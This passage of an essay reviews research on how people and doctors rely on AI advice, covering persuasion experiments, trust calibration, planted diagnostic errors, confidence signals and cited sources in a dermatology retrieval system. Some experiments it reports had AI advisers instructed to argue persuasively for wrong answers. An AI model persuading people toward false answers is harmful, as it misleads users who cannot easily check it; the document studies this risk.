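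The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students at a US university, differed only in that participants in the first learned the right answer after each conversation. The last question was one the participant had been unsure about. The researchers put the rate of switching by chance at about 40 percent.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students either to learn the right answers or not. Random assignment removed the concern that the first two groups, which took part at different times, might have differed in some other way. The experiment also made persuasion harder by ending with the question each participant had been most confidently right about (95 percent confidence on average). Anyone who switched therefore gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

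The table shows the percentage of participants who switched in the last conversation, by the adviser's record in the first four.

| Experiment | Adviser | Participants learned the right answers? | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
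| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who learned the right answers relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong four times, while those who did not learn them showed no significant adjustment. In the third experiment, those who had not learned the answers switched more often for the unhelpful adviser, though that difference could easily be chance. The groups were small, so some adjustment may have gone unnoticed. For example, the one-point gap in the second experiment is compatible with a true gap of up to about 14 points.

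The participants had some ability to recognise bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, those without feedback who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81 percent of the time when it was true and 48 percent when it was false. But they seem to have treated each bad argument as an isolated case, and in the last conversation they trusted the adviser as much as if it had always been right. Even people who had learned that an adviser was bad did not always act on that knowledge. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61 percent took its answer on the last question. Skitka's students similarly followed an aid that they underrated.

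In the third experiment, feedback also made people more likely to accept the helpful adviser's mistake. Of those who had seen it proved right four times, 67 percent gave up a correct answer when it then argued for a wrong one, compared with 38 percent of those who got no feedback. People had learned how far to trust the adviser in general, but not which of its answers to trust. A user who has watched a good tool succeed may therefore be less likely to catch its occasional error.

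The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. The researchers recruited 386 US adults online and had some of them play the adviser, with the same instructions as the model. Over all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's answer 65 percent of the time. The AI had an advantage even before either kind of adviser had a track record. When participants disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, they adopted the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human's 50 percent. After that, participants kept relying heavily on an AI with a good record and relied less on one with a mixed record, while a human adviser's record made little difference.

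These human advisers were not experts. They had struggled with the same questions, and about half the time they had to argue against their own first answer. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 is more persuasive than an ordinary person, but not how it would compare with a doctor or an engineer. Because the human advisers argued less well, their listeners were better able to tell true answers from false ones. In the last conversation, they switched to a true answer 65 percent of the time and to a false one 33 percent of the time. For GPT-5, the figures were 78 and 63 percent.

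Jones and colleagues also pooled the conversations in which the AI adviser's past record was unrelated to whether its current answer was right. People who had disagreed with the adviser accepted its answer 81 percent of the time when it was true and 71 percent of the time when it was false. At those rates, if a tool were right 60 percent of the time, only 63 percent of the answers people accepted would be right.

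Almost all of that small advantage came from people who were sure of their own answer. People who were 90 percent confident were about 17 points more likely to accept a true answer than a false one, compared with about one point for people who were 50 percent confident. But confidence was poor protection, because 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, although those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

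AI advisers are rarely instructed to deceive, as this one was. An ordinary chatbot's mistakes are accidental, and they could be easier or harder to spot than a deliberate case for a wrong answer. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and five short chats are a small sample of what people experience over months of use. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones outperform them.

### Where outcomes arrive late or never

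Jones and colleagues suspect that people usually don't get quick, clear feedback on a chatbot's answers. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula often finds out within seconds whether it works, but advice about diet or savings may take years to prove right or wrong. A job application can fail for many reasons besides a chatbot's advice on the covering letter, and some questions about history or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

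In medicine, the outcome can also mislead, because many complaints clear up whatever the patient does. Suppose that one in fifty people who ask about a symptom has an emergency, and that a chatbot tells everyone to rest at home. A user who consults it about ten separate symptoms has an 82 percent chance of never seeing it fail, in which case he will think it has a perfect record even though it cannot recognise an emergency. In Goldman's account, a novice can verify a treatment by seeing that treated cases recover faster than untreated ones, but a single patient sees only his own case.

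Decisive feedback on an adviser's answer may come too late to use. Yarza Navarro-Schär's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by a pastor in Florida. He alleges that over several weeks ChatGPT repeatedly called his symptoms harmless and reinforced his decision to stay at home, while people around him urged him to go to hospital. In July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs. If his account is right, he had conflicting advisers, as in Goldman's problem, and for weeks his survival could have looked like evidence that ChatGPT was right.

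### What models know and what people think they know

A user with no track record to go on has to judge each answer by its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this and compared them with the models. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give. The researchers recorded this internal confidence, which ordinary users never see, and asked people to estimate from the model's written explanation how likely the answer was to be right.

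The 301 participants judged AI answers to either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered the exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got between 50 and 63 percent of them right. All three models are now well out of date.

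The main measure was discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

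A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Some people saw a bare statement of about nine words, others a short explanation, and others a long one, typically 64 to 115 words. The longer the text, the more confident people were that the answer was right. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. In the tests with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, people who thought they knew the subject did not judge the answers significantly better than those who thought they didn't.

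### Lay trust in medical answers

People might be more careful with medical advice than with exam questions. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer them too. One person had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help. Four doctors rated 56 percent of GPT-3's answers as highly accurate and 44 percent as having low accuracy.

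In the first of three experiments, 98 members of the public read answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each one. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, 96 people who did not know the source judged whether each answer was valid. They accepted 95 percent of the accurate AI answers, 87 percent of the inaccurate ones and 81 percent of the doctors' answers. They also said they were about as likely to follow the inaccurate AI advice as the doctors' advice. In the third, 100 people saw answers labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI help, regardless of who had written them. The doctor label raised trust in the accurate AI answers but had no significant effect on trust in the inaccurate ones.

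The acceptance rates in the second experiment are close to those of the hypothetical novice who caught one wrong answer in ten. If a tool is right 60 percent of the time, and someone accepts 95 percent of its right answers and 87 percent of its wrong ones, 62 percent of the answers they accept will be right.

The 87 percent may make the problem look worse than it is. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the doctors rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were only doubtful. The doctors also knew that an AI had written them. Shekar and colleagues had six other doctors rate AI and human answers without knowing the source, and their ratings showed no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original raters, who knew the source, rated the AI answers lower. The comparison with real doctors also has a weakness, because the doctors' answers were hurried forum posts, which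 are not their best work and which participants found harder to understand.

People did better in a more recent survey, *But it sounded confident* by Denecke and Gabarron (2026). It showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. On average, 75 percent agreed that a piece of accurate advice was accurate, and 23 percent agreed that a piece of inaccurate advice was accurate. If a tool were right 60 percent of the time and people accepted its answers at those rates, 83 percent of the answers they accepted would be accurate.

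One likely reason is that these errors were easier to see. The researchers had asked an AI system to write inaccurate advice about familiar complaints, and had judged its accuracy themselves without having a clinician check it. But while three quarters of participants rejected the bad advice on heartburn, only 42 percent rejected the bad advice on chest pain, where a mistake could be fatal.

### Remedies tested on general users

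Stated uncertainty can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it matches the model's real chance of being right, but a remedy that only makes people more suspicious does not. Steyvers and colleagues had the models open some explanations with "I am not sure" and others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with more confident wording. When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing data, and nobody used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. The result also suggests that a chatbot that hedged every answer would lower reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Denecke and Gabarron found that a tentative tone made little difference, and participants generally thought the chatbot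 sounded confident anyway.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across these experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33 percent of the time, on questions where the model was right 39 percent of the time. They could tell which answers to doubt but did not have better answers of their own, which is the limit that Fok and Weld described. Wording that signals low confidence would still be useful to someone who could take the question to an expert.

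General warnings have been less effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle plausible but false AI answers. In one, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not significantly change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Jones and colleagues told all their participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but in their second experiment about nine in ten still switched to its answer.

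More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. These people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, catching more errors and relying on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested several introductions to a skin-lesion assessment tool on 418 UK adults. One introduction showed that slightly blurring or rotating a photograph could change the tool's verdict. It was the only one that reliably affected how closely people's trust in each prediction matched the tool's measured performance. But the experiment measured trust ratings, not whether people would have acted on the right predictions. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, and their trust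 did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

Explanations often make people rely more on an AI's answers, including wrong ones. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers, whereas links to sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on the incorrect ones. An explanation may only make an answer feel complete, without making it easier to check as a source does. The experiment doesn't show whether citations help specialists in the same way.

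People may judge an adviser's answer better when they can argue with it than when they can only read an explanation. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants saw only a one-line hint with the adviser's answer. In the early rounds without feedback, participants who disagreed with the hint switched to its answer 25 percent of the time when it was true and 32 percent when it was false. Among those who had a conversation with the adviser, the figures were 81 and 48 percent. Conversation made people better at telling true answers from false ones, but they also accepted more false answers than with the hint alone.

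A forced pause makes users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance and could improve the joint performance of person and AI. Better joint performance means that people did more than reject the AI's answers at random. But how well the method works depends on what the user knows. All the participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had given their own answer first, and many still abandoned it. A novice's first answer may be little more than a guess, so he has no reason to defend it against a fluent adviser.

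## Doctors given deliberately wrong AI advice

Doctors can check an AI's answer against their own knowledge, so they should benefit from its good advice and catch more of its mistakes than the people in these experiments did. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, found little sign that doctors benefited. In late 2023, 50 US doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual sources, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

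The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. After statistical adjustment, access to GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 2 points, with a 95 percent interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The doctors had no training in how to question the model, whereas the researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave it when it worked alone. The doctors may also have stuck to their first idea and dismissed good suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested neither explanation, and GPT-4 is now long out of date.

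### What trained doctors gained from GPT-4o

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) then ran three linked trials with doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on language models. According to LUMS, the course took 20 hours and covered how to recognise when an AI is wrong. The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 60 doctors, 58 of whom finished. The researchers randomly gave half the doctors GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Everyone had 75 minutes for up to six written cases.

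Doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4 percent on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 42.6 percent for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

Both groups in the Lahore trial took the course, so the trial measured the effect of GPT-4o on trained doctors and can't show whether the training explains the contrast with the American result. The contrast may also arise because GPT-4o was a newer model than GPT-4, and because the Lahore doctors who worked without AI had far more room to improve than their American counterparts.

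GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it. Yet LUMS also reports that doctors outperformed the AI in 31 percent of cases, which Qazi said involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Some of that 31 percent may be luck, because the side with the lower average will still sometimes do better on individual cases. But if the doctors did see things that GPT-4o missed, a good enough combination of the two would outperform either alone.

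### Wrong advice in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested what happens when the advice is bad. The 44 doctors in this trial, recruited between June and August 2025, had again received 20 hours of training. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or conventional resources. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

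*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these cases, a 55-year-old woman who has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that gets worse through the day. Her blood contains antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice instead suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that appeared nowhere in the case. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the errors were meant to be subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. In this case, a doctor could have caught the error by looking for the test result.

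| Average per case | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Every doctor in the trial had AI advice, so the trial shows that doctors do worse with flawed advice than with good advice, but not whether they do worse with flawed advice than with none. Doctors without AI scored 42.6 percent in the earlier trial, 30 points below the doctors given half-wrong advice in this one. That difference is not a reliable measure of the AI's benefit, because the earlier trial tested different doctors and may have used different cases and scoring.

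Bihorac describes a 2023 American experiment, led by Sarah Jabbour, that did measure how clinicians performed without AI. In it, 457 clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than without AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to help. Bad advice can therefore make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice, at least when it is consistently wrong in the same direction.

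The Lahore trial also can't show how much the course helped, because every doctor took it. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) says that AI training made no difference to automation bias in this trial, but showing that would have required an untrained group. The doctors might have done even worse without the course. The trial does show that after 20 hours of training, they were still vulnerable to errors they should have been able to spot.

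### How the scoring and the choice to consult affect the result

For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. According to MedPath, choosing the best diagnosis as most likely earned 18 points and choosing a reasonable alternative earned 9, while every other item earned at most 1. If the findings for and against each diagnosis were scored as separate one-point items, a perfect score was 30 points, and the choice of most likely diagnosis accounted for 60 percent of it.

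An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis only 2 points, as Goh and colleagues had done. On the same assumption about the findings, the total would have been 23 points. The heavier weighting is defensible, since a patient's treatment depends on the diagnosis and not on how well the doctor argued for the other candidates. But it makes the "reasoning" score largely a measure of whether the doctor named the right disease, so the two rows of the table measure nearly the same thing.

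The averages also understate the effect of the wrong advice, because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in the three altered cases must be twice as large, or about 29 points for top diagnoses instead of 14.4. Doctors with access to wrong advice would then still have been right about 62 percent of the time in the altered cases, compared with about 90 percent for doctors with good advice.

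Some of the doctors may never have read the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the 29-point fall came entirely from those who did, the fall among them was about 41 points. The 29-point figure is the better guide to what happens when a hospital makes such a tool available, and the 41-point figure is the better guide to what happens when a doctor reads a wrong answer. Doctors may also be more likely to open the tool when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to judge its answer.

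The 62 percent is also not an error detection rate, because it includes doctors who were shown no error. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study that measured detection more directly, in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8 percent of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. About one in eight clinicians detected none, and the group did no better when the stakes were higher. Their detection rate is not far above the one in ten assumed earlier for a novice, though the encounters were simulated and the clinicians were at the start of their careers.

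### A traffic light for each answer

The third trial tested a way to help doctors decide which answers to doubt (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). Each of the 72 trained doctors received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two kinds of information about how reliable they were. For both groups, the recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases.

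According to the trial's registration, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva under the same title, doctors who opened the advice panel first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that the model makes mistakes. Below that was a colour-coded rating for the particular case, based on the average of three models' confidence scores for the recommendation (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was at least that high but below 100 percent, and green meant it was 100 percent. Even a green rating came with a warning not to rely too heavily on the answer.

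Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Syfrah lists the same points for each item as in the planted-error trial, so most of the gain probably came from better top diagnoses. The gain is about half the 14-point loss in that trial, but the doctors and the model were different, and the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The researchers introduced the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown. Given the earlier evidence on general and specific warnings, the traffic light seems more likely to have produced the gain, because it was specific to each case.

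The light works only if at least one of the three models recognises the mistake and is sure enough to pull down the average. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80 percent. If two models are 95 percent confident in a wrong recommendation, the third has to rate it below 50 percent to turn the light red. A moderately low rating would leave it orange, and if all three models share the misconception, the doctor sees a reassuring colour on a wrong answer. This is Goldman's problem of the guru's followers again. If each model overlooks one error in five, all three overlook the same error less than 1 percent of the time when their oversights are independent, but 20 percent of the time when they always overlook the same errors.

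The trial probably made the models' job too easy. The researchers had inserted the errors, so ChatGPT-5.1 was not rating its own mistakes when it helped to set the light. In ordinary use it would be rating its own answers, including any errors it had failed to detect while writing them. The other two models come from different companies and might detect more of those errors.

A warning light that works well when half the answers are wrong can raise mostly false alarms when few are wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. In the trial, where half the answers were wrong, 89 percent of red lights would mark real errors. If the model were wrong 5 percent of the time, only 30 percent of red lights would. Doctors who check seven sound answers for every three bad ones may learn to ignore the light, as the operators described by Parasuraman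 and Riley learned to ignore their alarms.

### Wrong advice from colleagues

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, respond to the alarm about results like these by noting that wrong advice from a colleague misleads doctors too. Few people take this as a reason to stop asking colleagues. They think the right response to an adviser depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the doctor, and on whether the two make different mistakes. Rodman was also a researcher on the trial by Goh and colleagues.

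Some evidence supports the comparison with colleagues. In a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, described in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), doctors rated AI advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted it at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from an AI or a specialist. These doctors therefore seem to have been no more inclined to accept advice from an AI than from a person, unlike the laypeople in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, who gave in to an AI adviser more often than to a human one. These findings do not show whether doctors are as good at catching an AI's mistakes as a specialist's.

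The comparison is weaker in other respects. A flaw in a popular model can mislead doctors in thousands of hospitals in the same week, whereas a hospital's specialists do not all miss the same things. When a trainee suggests ALS, Bihorac can ask which finding pointed to it and how the trainee explains the drooping eyelids. A doctor can ask a chatbot the same questions, but its answers may depend heavily on what she has already told it.

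In a trial with 70 US doctors by Everett and colleagues, which Bihorac describes, the AI gave its opinion either before the doctor did or after seeing the doctor's list of possible diagnoses. In a small analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them, and 3 percent when it had gone first. A doctor who gets her own list back may take it as confirmation. Average scores were similar in both orders (85 percent with the AI first and 82 percent with the doctor first), so the repetition did no measurable harm in this trial. But a doctor and an AI that would have made different mistakes can end up making the same one if the AI sees the doctor's list first.

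### The four zones and the trials

There are four zones, depending on the two parties' relative accuracy and how much their errors overlap. In the table, "same mistakes" means that the less accurate party is never right when the more accurate one is wrong.

| | Same mistakes | Different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| AI more accurate | Follow the AI, because changing its answer can only do harm | Follow the AI unless there is a specific reason to think it is wrong |
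| Doctor more accurate | Ignore the AI, because it adds nothing | Let the doctor decide, with the AI as a second opinion |

On written cases, most of the evidence suggests that AI is more accurate than doctors but makes different mistakes. In the first Lahore trial, GPT-4o scored well ahead of doctors on average, but they still beat it in 31 percent of cases. In principle, doctors and AI should do best together under these conditions, but they often haven't. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial on managing patients' care in which GPT-4 raised doctors' scores but made them take longer, and doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues found the same for diagnosis. According to an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, where AI is consistently better than doctors, it is also better than doctors and AI together,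 so human correction would probably make care worse.

The planted-error trial allows a rough test of that claim, because it shows what doctors did with good and bad advice. They were right about 90 percent of the time when the advice was sound, and by the estimate above about 62 percent of the time when it was wrong. If they behaved in the same way with any tool, then with one of accuracy p they would be right in a fraction

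0.905p + 0.617(1 − p)

of cases. With a tool that is right 60 percent of the time, that comes to 79 percent, so the doctors add a great deal. With one that is right 95 percent of the time it comes to 89 percent, and the patients would do better if the doctors simply copied it. The two are equal when the tool is right about 87 percent of the time. The trial's margin of error puts that point anywhere from about 80 to 88 percent.

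Doctors whose adviser was right in only three of six cases scored 76 percent, better than the adviser would have scored alone. Doctors with the unaltered adviser scored 90 percent, worse than the adviser itself, which the researchers describe as free of errors. Both groups had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but whether it helped depended on how good the adviser was. The break-even point, the accuracy above which doctors do better by copying the model, is lower if natural errors are harder to spot than planted ones. If doctors were right only 30 percent of the time when a model made its own mistakes, they would do better to copy it once it was right more than 76 percent of the time.

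Zwaan and colleagues' argument also bears on whether the misled doctors acted unreasonably. Fok and Weld's objection to judging reliance by its outcome applies here, because a trial in which half of the advice is wrong makes a generally sensible habit of relying on AI look worse than it is. But this defence is weaker in the case of the woman with the drooping eyelids. Her notes included her antibodies but not the test that the AI cited, so a doctor who accepted the diagnosis of ALS showed automation bias, even if the model was usually right.

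The larger difficulty is that a doctor with a patient rarely knows whether the AI is more reliable than she is on that case. Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases, and an AI that does much better than a doctor on a tidy summary might do much worse than her with a confused patient. Goh and colleagues warned against concluding from their result that a model should diagnose without supervision.

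Hospitals can act on the zones more easily than individual doctors can, because they can measure accuracy over many cases and divide the work accordingly. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, published by the radiologists' society RSNA, describes a proposal to let an AI screening system clear normal results on its own. Another proposal is for a trauma centre to let the AI read chest X-rays first overnight, and to have doctors read them first when teaching trainees.

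To find the right zone, a hospital needs to see how the doctor and the AI each answer without the other. Bihorac suggests asking anyone who sells a diagnostic tool to demonstrate this. The doctor and the AI get the same case, each records an impression before seeing the other's, and the hospital looks at what happens when they disagree. Having the doctor answer first helps the hospital measure her own judgement, even if it doesn't protect her from wrong AI advice. Bihorac also describes an experiment with 48 doctors listening to heart sounds, in which recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy as the AI became less reliable.

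Suppose the hospital tries this on 200 cases. The AI and the doctor are both right in 120, only the AI is right in 40, only the doctor in 20, and neither in 20. The AI is then right 80 percent of the time and the doctor 70 percent, and someone who always picked the correct answer when either had it would be right 90 percent of the time. With a RAIR of 70 percent, the doctor gets 12 of the 40 cases wrong where only the AI was right. To be more accurate than the AI overall, she then needs an RSR above 60 percent, which means keeping her own answer in more than 12 of the 20 cases where only she was right.

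## Dermatologists shown AI answers with sources

An AI system can make its answers easier to check by showing its sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, a program searches a library for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer and cites the passages it used. A doctor can compare the answer with a cited guideline as well as her own memory. But because the same system chose the passages and wrote the answer, this check is less independent than if she looked up the question herself.

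Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a retrieval system for dermatology. For questions from existing tests, it searches 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook. It collects the 50 passages that best match the question and checks whether they are enough to answer it. If they aren't, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in all. It then gives the ten best passages to a language model and instructs it to answer only from them and list the ones it used.

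Retrieval helped weaker models most. On the open-ended questions from recent case reports, it raised accuracy by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 and 3.4 points for GPT-5. These figures cover only the questions for which CORA rated the retrieved evidence as sufficient, which were fewer than half.

### What the doctors did with CORA's answers

In a trial registered in June 2026, 46 doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. All but three had finished their specialist training, and 20 had done so at least ten years earlier. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They rated each passage on "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?" and then kept or changed their own answer. The researchers highlighted relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and textbook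 so that doctors would judge the text rather than the source's reputation. They did not warn the doctors that some of the AI's answers would be wrong, or tell them afterwards which ones were.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent without CORA to 82.6 percent with it. Of the 736 answers, 498 were right both times and 105 were wrong both times. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 87. Only one doctor did worse with CORA.

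When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched in 110 of 171 cases, a RAIR of 64 percent. Doctors who were right kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong, an RSR of 65 percent. The other 17 cases account for most of the 23 spoiled answers. The remaining six must have been right answers that CORA had agreed with, so they may have been slips.

The same counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it. They lost more by rejecting its right answers (61 times) than by accepting its wrong ones (17 times). Even if they had kept all 48 of their own right answers that CORA contradicted, they would have reached only 85 percent.

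### When a source seemed to support the answer

The doctors' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

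The doctors resisted wrong answers 92 percent of the time when no source seemed to support them, but only 35 percent of the time when one did, giving up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These groups are small, and the 35 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53 percent. But the interval for the 92 percent starts at 79, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Apparent support from a source was some evidence that CORA's answer was right. In these disagreements, a source seemed to support 71 percent of CORA's right answers, but also 48 percent of its wrong ones, which is a high share. Among the 192 questions that three doctors rated, the reported percentages similarly imply that CORA gave 24 wrong answers and that most of the raters saw support for 11 of them.

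The counts don't quite support the conclusion that the doctors should have been more suspicious. In the 219 disagreements where one side was right, the doctors' final answers were right 141 times. They would have been right 146 times if they had switched to CORA's answer exactly when a source seemed to support it, and 171 times if they had always switched, because CORA was right twice as often as the doctor even when no source seemed to support it.

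CORA was right in 78 percent of such disagreements. With a less accurate system, the doctor's rating of the sources could be more useful. If the ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as they did for CORA, they would be a good guide to whether to switch when the AI was right in about 40 to 64 percent of disagreements. Above that range, the best policy would be to follow the AI whatever its sources, and below it, to ignore the AI. These thresholds come from small numbers and treat all mistakes as equally harmful, which they are not in a clinic.

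### How a real source can accompany a wrong answer

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. Chatbots can cite sources that don't exist. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedics with the records in PubMed, a medical database, and found that only 49 percent were correct in every detail, though some of the errors may have been trivial misprints. CORA largely avoids citing nonexistent sources because it cites passages from a fixed library.

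The second question is harder. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question. Suppose a doctor is shown an AI's answer to a question about treating rosacea in a pregnant woman. The AI recommends doxycycline and cites a genuine guideline passage that recommends the drug for rosacea. Doctors normally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy, but the guideline may say so in a section that the search did not return. The passage is accurate and supports using doxycycline for rosacea, so to catch the mistake, the doctor has to notice that it doesn't address pregnancy.

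A citation also doesn't necessarily show where an answer came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that users tend to assume the cited document influenced the statement next to it, which may be untrue. A model could answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that fits. This does no harm if the passage proves the answer, but a wrong answer may also come with a source that seems to support it.

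Doctors value sources partly for reassurance. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, primary care doctors said that checking an AI's references gave them a sense of security. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) found that 30 urologists preferred a chatbot with linked guideline passages to ChatGPT for accuracy, trust and ease of checking. Their preference was reasonable, since the chatbot's recommendations were correct 73 percent of the time and ChatGPT's 50 percent. However, the experiment did not test whether the passages helped urologists reject incorrect recommendations. Citations can also raise trust without good reason. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), randomly chosen citations raised people's trust ratings about a third as much as relevant ones did.

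### Did the sources cause the doctors to defer?

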